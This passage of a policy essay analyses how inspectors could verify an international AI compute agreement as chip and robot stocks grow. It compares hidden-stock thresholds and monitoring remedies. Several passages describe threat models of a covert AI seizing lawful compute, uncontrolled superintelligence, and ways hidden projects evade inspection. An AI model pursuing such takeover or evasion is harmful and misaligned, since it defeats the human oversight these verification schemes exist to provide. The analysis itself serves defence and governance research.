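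Building bigger plants and data centres would add less to this problem than building more of them. If the trends in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* continue, the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 will contain 2 million chips and draw 9 gigawatts. Ten sites of that size could hold the world's entire stock of AI chips from early 2026. Accounting for the chips inside each site would still be difficult. If chips last about five years, as another commenter believes, a site with 2 million would replace around 1,100 a day. One day's replacements would exceed the threshold quantity under MIRI's halt, so inspectors would have to monitor repairs as closely as traffic through the site's gate.

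The treaty could bar a chip or robot factory from starting production until it has working cameras, counters and a place in the inspection schedule. Builders would complain about the delay, but the rule would give them a reason to install the instruments early. IAEA rules similarly apply before a nuclear plant opens, requiring a state to provide preliminary information on a new plant as soon as it decides to build it.

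### Robots that build robots

Robot production could outgrow its inspectors faster than chip production does, if robots start to make most of what goes into new robots. Each new batch would then add to the workforce that built the next one. A simple model gives the growth rate:

growth per year = share of robots building robots × hours each works in a year ÷ robot-hours needed per new robot

If half of all robots build other robots, each works 7,000 hours a year, and a new robot takes 5,000 hours of work to build, the stock of robots grows at a continuous rate of 70% a year and doubles in about a year. If a new robot takes 15,000 hours, the stock doubles in about three years. The hours per robot include its share of the work of mining, making parts and constructing factories. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody knows the real number of hours because no such industry exists.

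Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* reaches a similar figure by a different method. It argues that robots and their factories could reproduce themselves about once a year with current physical technology, provided AI could do all the mental work. Improvements in design and production would then shorten the doubling time. Plan A evidently assumes that industry could grow even faster than its cap allows, which is a doubling every six months.

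Many economists don't expect explosive growth. In *Additional research for Plan A*, Larsen describes the mainstream view as continued growth of about 3% a year, which would double output in 23 years. He expects explosive growth himself, and says that economists have done little work that takes very capable AI seriously. The practical objection is that production can grow only as fast as its slowest input. Robots can work all night, but they can't make concrete cure much faster or get a mining permit approved sooner. If each robot needed a fixed number of precision gears and the supply of gears doubled only every two years, robot production could not double every year for long.

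The two forecasts imply very different shares of robots that are new to inspectors. If inspectors count every robot once a year and the stock doubles every three years, 21% of the robots at each count will be ones they have not seen before. The share rises to 50% if the stock doubles every year, and to 75% if it doubles every six months.

A hidden factory complex, unlike a hidden stock of chips, might grow. If a country secretly kept 10,000 robots and their number doubled every six months, it would have about 10 million after five years. If the treaty limited declared robots to one doubling a year, the hidden stock would double relative to the declared stock each year. But 10 million robots need materials, power and buildings on a scale that satellites can see, so the complex would have to stop growing while it was still small enough to hide.

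### When a large lawful stock helps

A reply on behalf of Plan A, posted under the AI Futures Project's announcement, says that a covert project with 100,000 chips would confer little strategic advantage in a world full of legal compute, but might confer a larger one after a shutdown if it improved its algorithms tenfold or a hundredfold over the 2030s. The reply adds that the result isn't obvious in either case. This is nearly the opposite of the argument so far, which suggests that growth makes every hidden chip more dangerous.

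In one branch of Plan A, the 500,000 H100-equivalents hidden by a covert project would be 0.25% of the world's total at the start of 2029, but by 2032 they would equal only 0.01% of the US cap. Any weapon or cyberattack the project developed would face defences built with the help of much larger AI systems.

This advantage depends on how much compute goes missing at the start. A commenter under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the plan's estimate that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% range) without giving the US unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that preparations begin a year before the deal and that both sides act competently. The comment gives a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, three times the amount in the branch, before allowing for later detection. One of the plan's defenders replies that algorithms spread to covert projects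 while compute does not, which is why Plan A mainly lets compute grow. Growing compute protects the legal developers' lead, but new algorithms would still make the hidden project more capable.

A large legal stock of chips and robots is also dangerous in itself. Larsen reports that Tom Davidson calls the chips "dry tinder", because the rules keep them away from dangerous research today but a government could redirect them within days if the rules broke down. Another critic, who would rather dismantle the chip industry, argues that the stock makes Plan A *more* vulnerable to covert projects. A secret group that built a smarter AI could use it to seize a few percent of the legal compute and exploit a huge existing robot economy. With little compute and few robots, the same AI would have to build an industry first, and other countries would probably notice.

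Both sides could be right because they are worried about different things. A large stock of lawful chips makes hidden chips less valuable, but it increases the value of a hidden model that could take control of the lawful chips.

### Absolute and relative thresholds

To see how much the choice of threshold matters, suppose 300,000 H100s are missing from a stock of 20 million. Each year a fifth of the missing chips fail, and the owner can't replace them. Meanwhile, the lawful stock doubles every year, and better algorithms cut the compute everyone needs for a given model by a factor of three each year.

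After five years, about 98,000 of the hidden chips still work. Because each operation now achieves 243 times as much, these chips can do about 80 times as much useful training as the original 300,000 could at first. Meanwhile, the lawful stock has grown to 640 million, so the hidden share has fallen from 1.5% to 0.015%. A verifier who feared that somebody would reach a fixed level of danger would consider the problem about 80 times worse, while one who feared losing a race would consider it about 100 times smaller.

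| Threat | What the danger depends on | Effect of more lawful production |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model that is dangerous at a fixed level of capability | Absolute size of the hidden stock, and how good algorithms are | No protection, unless lawful AI can defend against the model |
| Designing a pathogen or carrying out a major cyberattack | Mostly absolute size | Some protection if defences improve too |
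| Overtaking legal developers in a race to superintelligence | Hidden stock relative to lawful stock | Strong protection |
| Winning a long war through industrial output | Hidden and declared robots relative to the rival's | Protection only if the rival's production grows as well |
| Seizing a building or a small territory with armed robots | Absolute size, compared with the forces nearby | Little protection |
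| Breakout with declared chips or robots | Size of the declared stock | More danger |

MIRI and Plan A disagree about the first threat. If one uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everybody, the threshold must be absolute, even if other countries own a thousand times as much compute. A relative threshold is enough if the covert project is always years behind and the leading AI systems are safe. Plan A's relative threshold therefore depends on its assumption that the legal developers solve the safety problem first. Even then, weapons that are easier to make than to defend against would require an absolute limit.

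Factory robots need only a relative threshold, but armed robots need an absolute one. An agreement could contain both kinds, but it should state which applies to each limit, because an absolute threshold can require more than 300,000 random checks where a relative one requires only 300.

### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is slower growth, but it removes only part of the problem. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the tolerable undeclared share of the stock under an absolute threshold shrinks 12-fold in a year when the stock quadruples, sixfold when it doubles and threefold even when it does not grow. Slower growth helps more with the number of factories, because an inspectorate that can double each year could keep up with an industry that did the same. The drawback is that the lawful stock would grow less relative to any hidden stock, so parties that rely on a relative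 threshold would lose some protection.

Reducing the number of sites would help whichever threshold applied. The MIRI Technical Governance Team would require each member to consolidate its chips into monitored clusters under that member's control. If a country moved its chips from 200 data centres to ten, inspectors could stay at all ten, leaving no gaps between random visits to exploit. The AI Futures Project's "mutually assured compute destruction" would also be easier to arrange with fewer targets. However, a government that seized ten large sites in a breakout would have most of its compute ready to use, and companies could no longer build freely where power is cheap. Consolidation also would not stop undeclared sites from training a large model together, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes as possible with around 5,000 chips at each site.

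Continuous monitoring shortens the time until inspectors intervene, which raises the threshold quantity. In the earlier calculation, going from annual visits to a response within 12 days raised it from 32 chips to about 1,000. No other remedy raises it as much without new chips. But monitoring is useful only if somebody acts on what the instruments record. The leak at the Thorp nuclear plant lasted for months even though the plant had continuous monitoring. Monitoring also has to cover the whole site, including spare parts and waste, where nuclear operators have repeatedly lost track of plutonium.

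Built-in attestation comes closest to removing the sampling problem. If every chip answered a challenge each day, inspectors would not need a sample, and the cost per chip would stay about the same as the stock grew. But the number of false alarms would grow with the stock. If each chip had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing its daily check by accident, a stock of 10 million would produce 1,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could ask for a second test before sending anybody, but the false alarms would still help a country hide a real loss. One flaw could also defeat the check on every chip at once, so some physical sampling would have to continue.

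Better AI could take over much of the routine work, such as comparing shipping records and watching camera footage. That would weaken the argument about the inspectorate's size, since software can be expanded faster than a staff. The critic who expects agencies to grow no more than twofold a year concedes that AI assistants would probably help, but doubts they would eliminate bureaucratic delay. Software also can't make a government admit inspectors. The Tokai dispute lasted for years mainly because the operator would not open its equipment.

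None of these remedies directly finds chips outside the register, and most of the advanced ones are unproven. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent layers of verification, from security features in chips to interviews with staff, but says that many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attacks. The layers are also designed for activities that use thousands of chips for several months. If the threshold fell to a few dozen chips, it would be far below that scale. Whistleblowers and spies might still find a project that small, but inspectors could not guarantee that they would find it.

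The best combination for a growing industry is a few large, continuously monitored sites, attestation on new chips, and random physical checks that the attestation is accurate. Growth should depend on how well these measures work. Before the parties issued permits for the next year, the technical body would recalculate the threshold quantity from the latest evidence on algorithms and report how many chips inspectors had failed to account for in each country. If that number exceeded the threshold, the country would get no new permits until it had explained the missing chips. A country that wanted to expand quickly would therefore have to help inspectors keep up.
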